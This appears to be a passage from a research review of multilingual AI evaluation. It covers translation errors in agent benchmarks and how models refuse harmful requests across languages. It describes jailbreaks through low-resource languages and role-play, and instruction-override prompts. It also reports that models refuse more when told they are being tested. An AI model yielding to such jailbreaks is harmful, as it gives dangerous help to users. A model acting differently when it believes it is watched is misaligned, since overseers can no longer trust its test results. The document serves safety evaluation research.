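Other defects are harder to classify. One task's instruction is "Delete my contact from the US", but the phone has two American contacts. In English, the singular "contact" implies that there is only one, and Claude asked which to delete. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian nouns don't have to show number, and in those languages Claude deleted both. The paper's case list classifies this as a translation defect, but its introduction lists the same loss of grammatical cues under agent failures. The second classification seems at least as fair, because a native speaker could easily write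 the same sentence, and a careful agent should ask before deleting two contacts.

### How much of the gap comes from translation

To estimate how much each cause contributes, Caciolai and colleagues used a language model to diagnose a sample of Claude's failures on tasks it had solved in English. For each failure, this model compared the run with a successful English run and checked the translated task, the expected actions and the grader's reasons. It attributed the failure to the translation, the grader or the agent. If a translation error had led the agent into a mistake, the failure was counted as a translation error. The researchers left out crashed runs.

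| Cause | Tasks that failed in every run | Tasks that failed in some runs | All failed runs, weighted | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent failure | 33% | 75% | 55.4% | 50.3–60.7% |
| Translation defect | 59% | 12% | 34.5% | 29.5–39.1% |
| Grader error | 8% | 13% | 10.1% | 7.1–13.5% |

Looking only at tasks that failed every time would make translation seem like the main cause of failure. A translation error is present in every run of a task, while an agent's mistake or a grader's odd decision may occur in only one, so tasks that always fail are the most likely to have a bad translation. Translation accounted for 59% of failed runs on these tasks, 12% on other tasks, and about 35% overall. These figures imply that the tasks that always failed supplied about 48% of all failed runs (0.48 × 59% + 0.52 × 12% ≈ 35%).

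The 35% is a share of failed runs, so it best describes Claude's gap for a single attempt. Translation probably accounts for a larger share of the pass@3 gap, because it is the main reason some tasks fail in every run.

The researchers also estimated how many tasks translation had made impossible. They had usable results for 6,056 task-language pairs, each consisting of one task in one of the ten other languages. Claude solved 74.5% of them at least once, so those were still solvable. They checked samples of the rest for translation defects.

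| Result in English | Pairs never solved in the other language | Share blamed on translation | Estimated pairs broken by translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run succeeded | 435 | 59% | 257 |
| Some runs succeeded | 382 | 16% | 61 |
| No run succeeded | 728 | 10% | 72 |

The total is about 390 pairs, or 6.4%. A comparison with successful English runs would miss the tasks in the last row, which had none, so the researchers checked the translated text directly against the English.

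The 6.4% figure is substantial next to the 8.2-point gap in the same data, where Claude solved 82.7% of tasks at least once in English and 74.5% in the other languages. The first two rows of the table, where Claude could solve the task in English, make up 5.3% of all pairs. If Claude could solve most of these once they were repaired, the pass@3 gap would shrink to roughly 3 points. This is a rough calculation from small samples, but it weakens the paper's conclusion that the gap mostly reflects the model's ability, at least when measured by pass@3.

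The 6.4% also leaves out translated tasks that are flawed but still solvable, such as the Indonesian "titles" task. Translation caused 12% of the failures on tasks that Claude solved in some runs, so a defect can make a task harder without making it impossible.

Five linguists checked the diagnosing model's labels in seven languages. They could not decide on 9 of 149 cases and agreed with the label in 128 of the other 140, or 91.4%. They saw each label before judging the case, which may have made them more likely to agree. In Japanese they confirmed only 15 of 22 labels, and several failures that the model had attributed to the agent turned out to be translation defects. They checked no Turkish cases, although Turkish had the highest estimated share of agent failures, at 77%. The confidence intervals account for which tasks were sampled but not for wrong labels.

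These estimates are all for Claude Opus 4.7. The other six models faced the same translation errors, but their shares could be quite different. A model with a larger gap has more failures that other causes must explain, though it may also be worse at guessing what a bad translation was meant to say.

A Spanish speaker asking about event titles would write "títulos" and avoid the job-title problem. A poorly translated test will usually understate an agent's capability for people who write their own requests. In a test of dangerous capabilities, that would make the agent look safer than it is. But people who put their requests through translation software may introduce the same errors themselves.

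### Expert correction

In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) measured the effect of having experts correct the translations. They work for LILT, which sells language services and so has a commercial interest in finding machine translation inadequate. They revised the Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese versions of all 165 machine-translated GAIA tasks in MAPS.

Some answer keys were translated incorrectly, so a correct answer to those questions would be marked wrong. One question asked for a three-letter country code, and the answer was CUB, for Cuba. This should have stayed in English, but the Arabic answer key had the word for a lion cub. Other keys kept English answers that needed translating. German chess players write a rook's move to d5 as Td5, from "Turm", but the German key still had the English Rd5.

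Translation errors can also make a task easier. One question that was supposed to be in German was in Italian and included the answer. In a Korean version of a riddle written backwards, the translator wrote the sentence forwards and left only the clue word reversed.

Software first checked for text in the wrong language, leaked answers, and missing numbers or web addresses. Language models then checked narrow points, such as whether the answer fitted the question. Bilingual linguists made corrections, which a second linguist and a machine learning researcher reviewed. The corrections changed 81% of the German tasks, every Hindi task, and between 85% and 92% of the tasks in the other languages.

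The table gives single-run accuracy, averaged over the five languages.

| Model | English | Machine translation | After correction | Gap before, in points | Gap after, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.7% | 38.9% | 58.3% | 27.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 41.1% | 62.5% | 32.8 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.4% | 38.8% | 60.0% | 40.6 | 19.4 |

The average gap fell from about 34 points to 13. The remaining gap ranged from 3.1 points for GPT-5.4 in German to 30.3 for Claude in Arabic.

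Some of the 21-point improvement may come from changes other than fixing translation errors. The linguists also practised transcreation. For example, they turned a question about returning bottles on an American road trip into one about Korean routes and a Korean recycling scheme. They also adjusted the difficulty of some tasks, while the English tasks stayed the same.

The scores before correction are also surprisingly low. In Hofman and colleagues' rerun of MAPS, GPT-5-mini averaged about 46% on GAIA outside English, higher than any of these three stronger models scored on the machine translations. That average covers more languages, and the setups may differ in other ways. Even so, the improvement Kim and colleagues found may not apply to the published MAPS scores.

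The results suggest fixing mismatches between question and answer before awkward wording. After correction, Gemini's result changed from wrong to right or the reverse in 67.9% of tasks where the linguists had flagged a mismatch, and in 40.6% of tasks where they had flagged awkward wording. Awkward wording probably matters less than the 40.6% suggests, because many tasks had both problems and an agent's result can also change between two runs of an identical task.

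### Tasks written by native speakers

Writing tasks in the target language from the start avoids translation errors. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues), a second paper from LILT, presents 300 programming tasks, 30 in each of ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Serbian, Spanish and Turkish. Native-speaking programmers wrote most of them, and an AI agent drafted about 10%. Reviewers rejected around a quarter of the tasks they examined.

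Each task depends on something local that the instructions don't fully explain. In a German accounting task, the agent has to assign the correct sales tax rate to each product in a list. Many of the product names are compound words whose last part determines the rate and whose first part is misleading. A test translated from English probably wouldn't include this problem.

GPT-5.5 did best, passing 63.1% of runs, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 61.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 60.2%. GPT-5.5's scores ranged from 51.3% in German and Hindi to 74.0% in Spanish. German was also among the weakest languages for the other two models. German has plenty of training text, so its low scores are likely due to harder tasks.

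The researchers also ran the German, Hindi and Chinese tasks with the instructions translated into English, using the three best models. Switching to English instructions changed the pass rate by at most 6.7 points, raising it in four of the nine comparisons and lowering it in five. The language of the instructions therefore made little difference for these tasks. But because the files and local rules stayed the same, the experiment can't show whether the agents would do better on an equally difficult problem with English data.

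Another comparison in the paper shows how unmatched tasks can mislead. With reasoning switched on, the three models passed 60.0% to 65.3% of runs on 19 hard English tasks from the original Terminal-Bench, but only 10.5% to 35.8% on 19 hard tasks from the new set. However, the researchers had classified the new tasks as hard because these three models and three others mostly failed them, so low scores were almost guaranteed whatever the effect of language.

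Scores on tasks written separately in each language are hard to compare, even when English is one of the languages. For *WorldBench*, Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 office tasks separately in seven languages, using ideas written by people, automated generation and checks by local annotators. A task counted as solved only if the agent also left unrelated files unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 58.4% of the American English tasks and 38.6% of the Chinese ones. Ranaldi and colleagues caution that the tasks may differ in difficulty, so the gap of about 20 points can't be attributed to language alone.

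### Choosing a method

The right kind of test depends on the question.

| Kind of test | What it can measure | What it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Large differences across many languages, at low cost | Small gaps, unless someone checks how many tasks the translation broke |
| Expert correction without local adaptation | The effect of language on otherwise identical tasks | Performance on problems that arise only in a particular country |
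| Expert correction with local adaptation | Performance on more realistic versions of existing tasks | The effect of language separately from the local setting |
| Native writing | Performance on real local problems | The gap from English, because the tasks are not matched |

Almost all matched tests start in English, so the translation errors are in the versions in other languages. If a test were written in Korean and then translated into English, the errors would be in the English version. If agents still did better in English, translation errors would be unlikely to explain the gap.

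## Refusal of single harmful requests in different languages

A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer the same request in another language. In 2023, several papers reported this way to jailbreak a model, or get around its training to refuse. They include *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, by Yong, Menghini and Bach, and *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, by Deng, Zhang and colleagues, which compared 30 languages. Both papers found more unsafe answers in low-resource languages, as Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter recount in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025).

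The usual explanation is that developers did most of their safety training in English. This training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, reports that in 2026 such training was still rare in other languages and covered only a handful of high-resource ones. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In most languages, then, a model refuses only if what it learned in English carries over, and this presumably carries over worst to the languages in which the model is weakest.

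But a model that is more willing to help in such a language may also be less able to help. Later experiments also found that English was the least safe language for some models and requests.

### Undisguised requests

Atil and colleagues tested six models in ten languages on 200 undisguised harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. GPT-4o graded the answers. The table gives the attack success rate (here, the share of requests that got an unsafe answer) for seven of the languages.

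| Model | English | German | Chinese | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 3.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.5% | 17.0% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 44.5% | 17.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 13.5% | 15.0% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
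| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 49.5% |

The four open-weight models fit the 2023 finding well. Llama 3.1 8B answered 6% of the requests unsafely in English and about half of them in Bengali and Telugu. Testing it only in English would have greatly underestimated how often it answers unsafely in other languages. The rate was also high outside the low-resource languages, at 46.5% in Turkish, which the researchers class as medium-resource.

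GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 barely fit the pattern. Claude gave unsafe answers more often in English than in most other languages, but the counts were small, with 12 in English and 3 in Bengali. On a second set of 520 requests, its rate of unsafe answers was 0.4% in English and at most 1.6% in any language. These results are better evidence that Claude refused nearly all harmful requests in every language than that it was less safe in English.

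The rate of unsafe answers in one language can also differ widely between the two sets. In Swahili, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 17% of the first set unsafely but 36% of the second. Garbled answers may partly explain the difference, because the researchers classed them as invalid rather than unsafe, which lowers the unsafe rate when a model writes a language badly.

### The exercise by national AI institutes

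Government institutes have run a similar comparison with human graders. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. Vij, Chua and colleagues report the results in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026).

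The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They started from 699 English prompts in five harm categories:

- Jailbreaking had 251 prompts, which tried to make the model override its instructions, for instance to give away a password.
- Privacy had 148 prompts.
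- Intellectual property violations, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 prompts each.

Translating the original prompts produced over 6,000 new ones. Native speakers checked the translations, and each institute graded the answers in the languages its staff knew. The Cantonese and Farsi prompts covered only some of the categories.

The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of answers that were safe and relevant. Models could give acceptable answers without refusing, because some prompts were harmless and others could be answered safely. In French, both models refused about 60% of prompts on average, yet more than 90% of their answers were acceptable on two of the three sets of prompts. Acceptability rates therefore cannot be compared with the refusal rates in other studies.

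Averaged over the languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The report keeps the models anonymous. The better one stayed above 80% in every language and the other above 60%. Scores in other languages were at most about 10 to 15 points below those in English. The institutes' findings for particular languages varied more than these averages suggest.

| Language | Comparison with English |
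|---|---|
| French | About 1 point apart on average, for both models |
| Cantonese | Unacceptable answers about equally common (privacy and intellectual property only) |
| Farsi | In 21 of 496 cases, only the Farsi answer was unacceptable; in 6, both were |
| Japanese | Attempts to override instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time against 26.3% for one model, and 33% against 23% for the other |
| Korean | Only about half of answers to jailbreaking prompts acceptable for at least one model |
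| Kiswahili | As for Korean; the two models also differed by up to 31 points within a category |

The Japanese figures come from a separate run by the Japanese institute. Jailbreaking was the weakest category in every language, especially outside English. On privacy, however, English responses scored lower for acceptability than those in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and about 14 for the other.

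The average gap in French is only 1 point because opposite effects nearly cancel out. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on requests for private information, and 8 to 10 points worse on attempts to override instructions.

Many answers weren't in the language of the prompt. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% in Mandarin. On one set of Japanese prompts, 62% of a model's answers were in English. If a model refuses more reliably when it writes in English, switching to English would make it look safer on Cantonese or Japanese prompts than it is when it answers in those languages. The published results don't separate answers in the prompt's language from answers in another language.

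The form of refusals also varied by language. Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean answers tended to avoid a flat "no". In Farsi, a model might skip the harmful question and answer a milder one. When asked about creating malware, for example, one model explained in English why this was unethical, but in Farsi it gave general information about software development without saying what was wrong with the request. Both answers count as safe. In Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

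An answer could also pass because the model had misunderstood the prompt. One French prompt told a model to avoid the topic of space travel, then asked it to decode a scrambled sentence about the Moon landings. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the largest country in the world, and so avoided the forbidden topic.

The institutes ran the test once per language, and most languages had few annotators, so small differences between languages are weak evidence. The large differences for Japanese are harder to attribute to these limitations. When an answer in English and the matching answer in another language got different verdicts, the content of the answers differed in over 80% of cases, so graders' personal judgment explains only a minority of the disagreements.

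### A statistical model of refusal

An attack success rate can't show why a model failed. Suppose a model refuses a request about theft in English but answers it in Thai. The model may be weaker in Thai generally, all models may be weaker in Thai, or the translation of this request may be odd. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*

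The study tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them small, fast versions such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model ran at up to four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Every configuration answered 315 harmful prompts from the MultiJail set ten times in each of ten languages: English, Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million answers as safe or unsafe.

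Zhang and colleagues then fitted an item response model. Exam designers use such models to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the student is a model configuration and a correct answer is a safe one. The probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ( *α* × [ (*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*) ] )

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first bracket is the configuration's ability to answer safely, and the second is the difficulty of the prompt. When they are equal, the probability is 50%.

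| Symbol | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* | Configuration | How safely it answers in English |
| *δ* | Configuration and language | How much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) it is in this language |
| *β* | Prompt | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| *γ* | Language | Extra difficulty of the language for every configuration and prompt |
| *τ* | Prompt and language | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
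| *α* | Prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer from less safe configurations |

In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero. For an invented request with *α* = 2 and *β* = 0, a configuration with *θ* = 1 therefore gives a safe answer with probability σ(2 × 1) = 88%.

Suppose that in Thai the configuration is slightly less safe (*δ* = −0.1), the language is slightly harder for everyone (*γ* = 0.1) and this request is much harder (*τ* = 0.4). The ability is then 0.9 and the difficulty 0.5, so the probability of a safe response is σ(2 × 0.4) = 69%. If *τ* were zero, it would be σ(2 × 0.8) = 83%. Most of the drop from English is specific to this request, so checking its translation would be a better first step than retraining the model in Thai. With *τ* at zero, a configuration with *δ* = +0.3 would answer the request safely 92% of the time, more often than in English.

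The equation alone doesn't determine the values of *γ* and *τ*, because raising *γ* for Thai by 0.5 and lowering every Thai *τ* by 0.5 would leave all the predictions the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave most alike across languages and held their *τ* close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of *τ* are small.

The results depend somewhat on these choices. When the researchers used a reference language other than English, the lists of the 100 prompts with the highest *τ* shared only about 55 prompts on average. The ranking of the models changed much less. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing the safety of models than for identifying exactly which prompts cause problems in which language.

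Zhang and colleagues tested the model by hiding some results and having it predict them. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen safe result a higher probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one, where guessing would score 50%. When they hid results at random, the model scored 94%, against 89% for looking up how often other configurations answered the same prompt safely in the same language. The model scored 87.5% when they hid a whole language. When they hid a whole family of models, the lookup did better, with 86% against 83%.

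In low-resource languages, the same model more often gave a mixture of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, so a test that runs each request only once can miss unsafe answers. A user who is refused can ask again. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, three attempts will get at least one answer 49% of the time.

### Models that failed most often in English

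GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, consistent with the 2023 finding. But 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest attack success rate in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 DeepSeek ones and 2 of the 5 Claude ones.

The 61 configurations are settings of only 16 models, so the 22 are not fully independent. When Zhang and colleagues used one setting per model, English was the worst language for 6 of 16. DeepSeek gave unsafe answers to only about 3% of prompts overall, so its reversal concerns few answers, but Grok's reversal was large. The Grok models without a reasoning step gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali. With reasoning, the figures were 10.0% and 6.8%.

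Grok may have seemed safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the requests. To check this, the researchers used another model, GPT-4.1 mini, to find answers that showed Grok had not understood the language. They then removed those answers, along with requests that Grok's interface had blocked.

| Language | Attack success rate, Grok models | After removing these cases |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
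| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The correction hardly changed the results. Incomprehension was most common in Javanese, at 4% of answers. The check also flagged 0.6% of the English answers, which gives an idea of its error rate.

The check could only find obvious failures, though. It counted every refusal as a sign of understanding, so it would miss a model that recognized one alarming word and refused without following the rest. It also couldn't detect an answer that was harmless only because the model wrote the language poorly. But the researchers also read 300 pairs of prompts and answers from the configurations that did worst in English. The English answers gave detailed help, while those in low-resource languages were short refusals. Bengali users of these models were more likely to get a refusal, whether or not the model had understood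 the request.

Nobody has explained the reversal. The prompts may work better in English because they were written in it, but that should affect every model, and the reversal varies mostly by developer. It also appeared in a second set of prompts, XSafety, where English was again the worst language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Those 22 included eight GPT configurations and only half of the Grok ones, so which models show the reversal also depends on the prompts.

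Differences between languages may also come from classifiers, separate programs that many products use to screen requests and answers for harmful content. The Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear whether safety is worse in languages other than English because of the models, the classifiers or both, and recommends testing them separately. In the Grok experiment, the interface blocked less than 1% of requests in each of the four languages, so blocking can't account for the reversal.

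### The effect of translation quality

Translation errors caused about a third of Claude's failed runs in OmnilingualGAIA2, but they seem to matter much less for single harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found that automatic scores of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*. A single question has fewer parts to keep consistent in translation than an agent task.

Automatic scores are a crude measure and agreed only weakly with native speakers' ratings, but those ratings were no better at predicting *τ*. The native speakers rated 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems. Errors this rare can't explain much of the overall variation, even if they have a large effect where they occur.

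Some mistranslations did have a large effect. In Bengali, a request about how to hot-wire a car became a question about how to warm one up, and a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling them medicine. Both prompts had very high values of *τ*. If models were merely answering an innocent question, these values would make them look less safe than they are. Mistranslation may not fully explain the hot-wiring result, though, because that request also had a high *τ* in six other languages, including Italian and Korean.

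Harmful requests are especially hard to translate because a translation model may soften them or refuse to translate them. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, had a separate model label 1,213 prompts as harmful or benign, in English and in 11 translations. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% benign after translation. Many of these changes are probably the labelling model's mistakes, because its labels differed from the original ones for 11% of the English prompts.

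Some prompts don't suit a refusal test in any language. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 MultiJail prompts as benign or mostly harmless. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Refusing such a question raises a model's safety score, although the refusal only makes the model less helpful.

### Direct requests and role-play

Al Sahili and colleagues also used their translations to test two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They compared 100 direct harmful requests with 90 that were each hidden in a long role-play. The table gives the refusal rate.

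| Model and type of request | English | Hindi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 94.0% | 84.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, role-play | 28.9% | 32.2% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, direct | 91.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, role-play | 18.9% | 58.9% | 24.4% |

In Hindi, Qwen refused fewer direct requests than in English but three times as many role-play requests. Refusal of role-play requests also rose sharply in Bengali, from 18.9% in English to 60.0% for Qwen and from 28.9% to 56.7% for Llama. In Turkish, however, Llama refused fewer requests of both kinds than in English, though the drop for role-play requests is small enough to be due to chance.

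The researchers suggest that the models are worse at following long role-plays in other languages, rather than more careful in them. Even when a model went along with the role-play, its answers were less harmful outside English. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 100, Llama's answers averaged 51 in other languages and 73 in English, while Qwen's averaged 55 and 73.

This explains the weaker answers better than it explains the extra refusals. A model that loses track of a story might refuse the harmful request inside it, but the experiment doesn't test this. Some of the weaker answers also result from the researchers cutting off every answer at 768 tokens, which leaves less room in languages that need more tokens per sentence. Refusals usually come in the first few sentences, so the limit should have had little effect on the refusal rates.

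If the explanation is right, a model that follows role-plays as well in Bengali as in English could lose the extra refusals, unless its safety training improves too. Both models here are small and several generations old, so newer ones may already have lost those refusals.

Qwen also refused safe prompts more often outside English, at rates between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other 11 languages compared with 6.4% in English. It refused direct harmful requests at a fairly stable rate across most languages, while Llama's rate dropped in most of them. A single safety score combining harmful and harmless prompts would have made the two models' problems look alike.

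### When a model knows it is being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may refuse more than it would in ordinary use. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, measured whether this depends on language. They gave four open-weight models 199 harmful and 200 benign requests in English, Bengali, Hindi, Kannada, Tamil and Telugu. They placed one of five short notes before each request, in the same language as the request. The plainest note said only that the model was a helpful assistant. The most explicit added that this was a formal safety evaluation and that unsafe answers would be recorded as failures.

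The explicit note raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by 10.6 points in English and by an average of 14.4 points in the five Indic languages. The Indic averages below are calculated from the refusal rates Garg and colleagues give for each language.

| Model | English, plain note | English, test note | Indic languages, plain note | Indic languages, test note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | 87.9% | 83.1% | 92.5% |
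| Qwen 3 32B | 80.9% | 91.5% | 68.4% | 88.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.9% | 84.4% | 69.4% | 86.5% |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4% | 89.4% | 79.1% | 90.3% |

For Qwen 3 32B, the gap between English and the Indic languages was 12.5 points with the plain note and 3.1 points with the test note. For Qwen 2.5 72B and Sarvam-M, the gap disappeared with the test note. So a test that a model recognizes can hide a language gap as well as inflate the scores. The exception was Gemma, which already refused more in the Indic languages, over 90% in Telugu and Kannada, and had little room to go higher.

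The note told the models they were being tested, so these figures don't measure how often they recognize a test by themselves. It also described unsafe answers as failures, which is close to an instruction to refuse. A fairer comparison is between two milder notes, which both said that someone was logging the conversation. Refusal was 4.6 points higher on average when the stated purpose of the logging was a safety team's review rather than service quality, and it was higher for every model in every language.

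Part of the rise came from greater caution toward requests in general. In the Indic languages, the explicit note raised refusal of benign requests from 6.9% to 11.3%, compared with a rise of only 1.1 points in English. The models became more careful with harmful requests in all six languages, but in the Indic languages they were worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

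## Separating the language of a request from its local setting

Translating a harmful request into Korean changes its language but usually leaves its setting in the United States. The translated request might ask how criminals steal American social security numbers. A fraudster in Seoul would be more interested in Korean identity numbers, banks and messaging apps, and a model that refuses the translated request may not refuse one about those.

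Some crimes never come up in translated tests. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fraud involving *jeonse*, a Korean system in which tenants pay the landlord a large lump-sum deposit. Translating an American request would not produce a request about *jeonse*.

Transcreation changes a request's language and gives it a Korean setting at the same time. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately. Scale AI, which produces data and tests for AI developers, built this test with the Korea AI Safety Institute and published it in May 2026.

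### Four versions of the same task

ROK-FORTRESS has 1,235 tasks. Of these, 389 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 382 crime and fraud, 370 political violence and terrorism, and 94 leaks of military or infrastructure information. Each task pairs a harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic. One harmful prompt, supposedly for a research paper, asks for ways to steal social security information. The paired harmless prompt asks how to protect a grandmother who has fallen for such a scam.

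The prompt writers worked in English and often used a jailbreak, such as a role-play or a fictional story. They refined the wording by trying it on Gemini, GPT, Claude and Llama models.

For 565 tasks the setting doesn't matter, so these have only an English and a Korean version. The other 670 have four:

| | US setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | Original prompt | Adapted, but still in English |
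| **Korean** | Translated | Transcreated |

To transcreate a prompt, contributors identified everything in it tied to the United States. They replaced each item with a Korean equivalent of similar function and scale, translated the prompt, and translated it back into English to check the meaning. This took 30 to 60 minutes per task, compared with 10 to 25 minutes for tasks that needed only translation.

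Local equivalents of a request are never exact. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a detailed answer to a request about getting an untraceable gun in Dallas, but refused the same request about Incheon and cited local law. South Korea restricts guns much more tightly than Texas, so the second request is more obviously illegal, and some of the model's apparent reaction to Korea may be a correct reading of Korean law.

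### The risk score and the two effects

Each task comes with one to seven yes/no questions about the model's answer, where "yes" means the answer contains something harmful. A panel of three LLM judges decides each question by majority vote. The risk score is

*S* = (Σ *wᵢyᵢ*) / (Σ *wᵢ*)

where *yᵢ* is 1 for a "yes" to question *i* and 0 for a "no", and *wᵢ* is a weight from 1 to 3 that depends on the kind of harm. Lee and colleagues then define two differences:

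- language effect = *S*(English) − *S*(Korean)
- setting effect = *S*(English, US setting) − *S*(English, Korean setting)

A positive number means that the Korean version produced less harm. An invented fraud task shows the calculation.

| Does the answer explain how to... | Weight | English, US | Korean, US | English, Korea | Korean, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| obtain the victims' data? | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
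| turn the data into a working fraud? | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| contact the victims? | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| schedule the whole operation? | 2 | No | No | No | No |
| **Risk score** | | **80%** | **50%** | **60%** | **50%** |

The original scores (3 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 80%. The language effect in the US setting is 80 − 50 = 30 points, and the setting effect in English is 80 − 60 = 20 points. If the two effects added up, the transcreated version would score 80 − 30 − 20 = 30%. It scores 50% because the language effect in the Korean setting is only 60 − 50 = 10 points. The difference between the two language effects, here 30 − 10 = 20 points, is called the interaction. A positive interaction means the Korean setting weakens the language effect.

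### Less harmful output in Korean

Lee and colleagues tested 14 models. Five are closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through the developer's service, five are open-weight models from outside Korea, and four are Korean. On average, using Korean lowered the risk score by about 10 points, and using a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. Both lowered the score in all four subject areas. The reduction from language ranged from 7.9 points for weapons to 12.9 for information leaks.

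The researchers describe the language effect as about 2.5 times the setting effect, but they measured the language effect on the 565 tasks without a local setting and the setting effect on the other 670. The ratio could be different if both were measured on the same tasks. The direction of the language effect is more certain, because 13 of the 14 models also scored lower in Korean on the tasks set in the US.

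Results varied greatly by model. Mistral Large 3 had a language effect of 28 points, while Qwen 3 and Gemini 3 Pro were no less harmful in Korean on the tasks without a local setting. K-EXAONE, a Korean model, had the largest setting effect, at 12 points. Average risk scores ranged from 6 to 51 across models, so the model made more difference than the language.

An abstract on Scale AI's website reports that the Korean setting weakened the language effect in "many models", but the evidence for this is weak. The interaction between language and setting was positive for 10 of the 14 models, which could easily be chance. Only K-EXAONE (7.7 points) and Kanana 2 (7.0 points) still showed a clear interaction after correction for the number of models tested.

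The averages also hide cases in which a model refused a prompt in English but complied in Korean. Lee and colleagues examined 1,048 cases in which a model complied in only one of the two languages. It complied only in English in 711 of them and only in Korean in 336. An English-only test would have recorded those 336 as safe.

### The same requests without the jailbreaks

The researchers next reduced every harmful prompt to one or two plain sentences, such as a direct question about how to make a bomb. They measured how often each model complied rather than how harmful its answer was. Compliance averaged only 9.6%, and the gap between English and Korean nearly disappeared, at 0.9 points.

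That small average combines opposite results. The closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while the open-weight models from outside Korea complied 6.0 points more often. Among the Korean models, HyperCLOVA X complied 15.0 points less often in Korean and Kanana 2 7.1 points less often, but K-EXAONE and Solar Open hardly changed.

An English test with plain requests would therefore have understated how often the open-weight models comply in Korean, while the same test with jailbreaks would mostly have overstated the harm in their Korean answers.

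### Two possible causes

Lee and colleagues propose two explanations for the lower scores in Korean. One is that translation may have spoiled the wording that made the jailbreaks work, since their writers had refined them in English. The other is that models treat Korean itself as a sign of risk and become more cautious about everything.

The results on plain requests support the first explanation for the open-weight models. These requests contained no jailbreaks, so there was no clever wording to spoil, and the models became less safe in Korean, as earlier studies had found for many open-weight models and languages.

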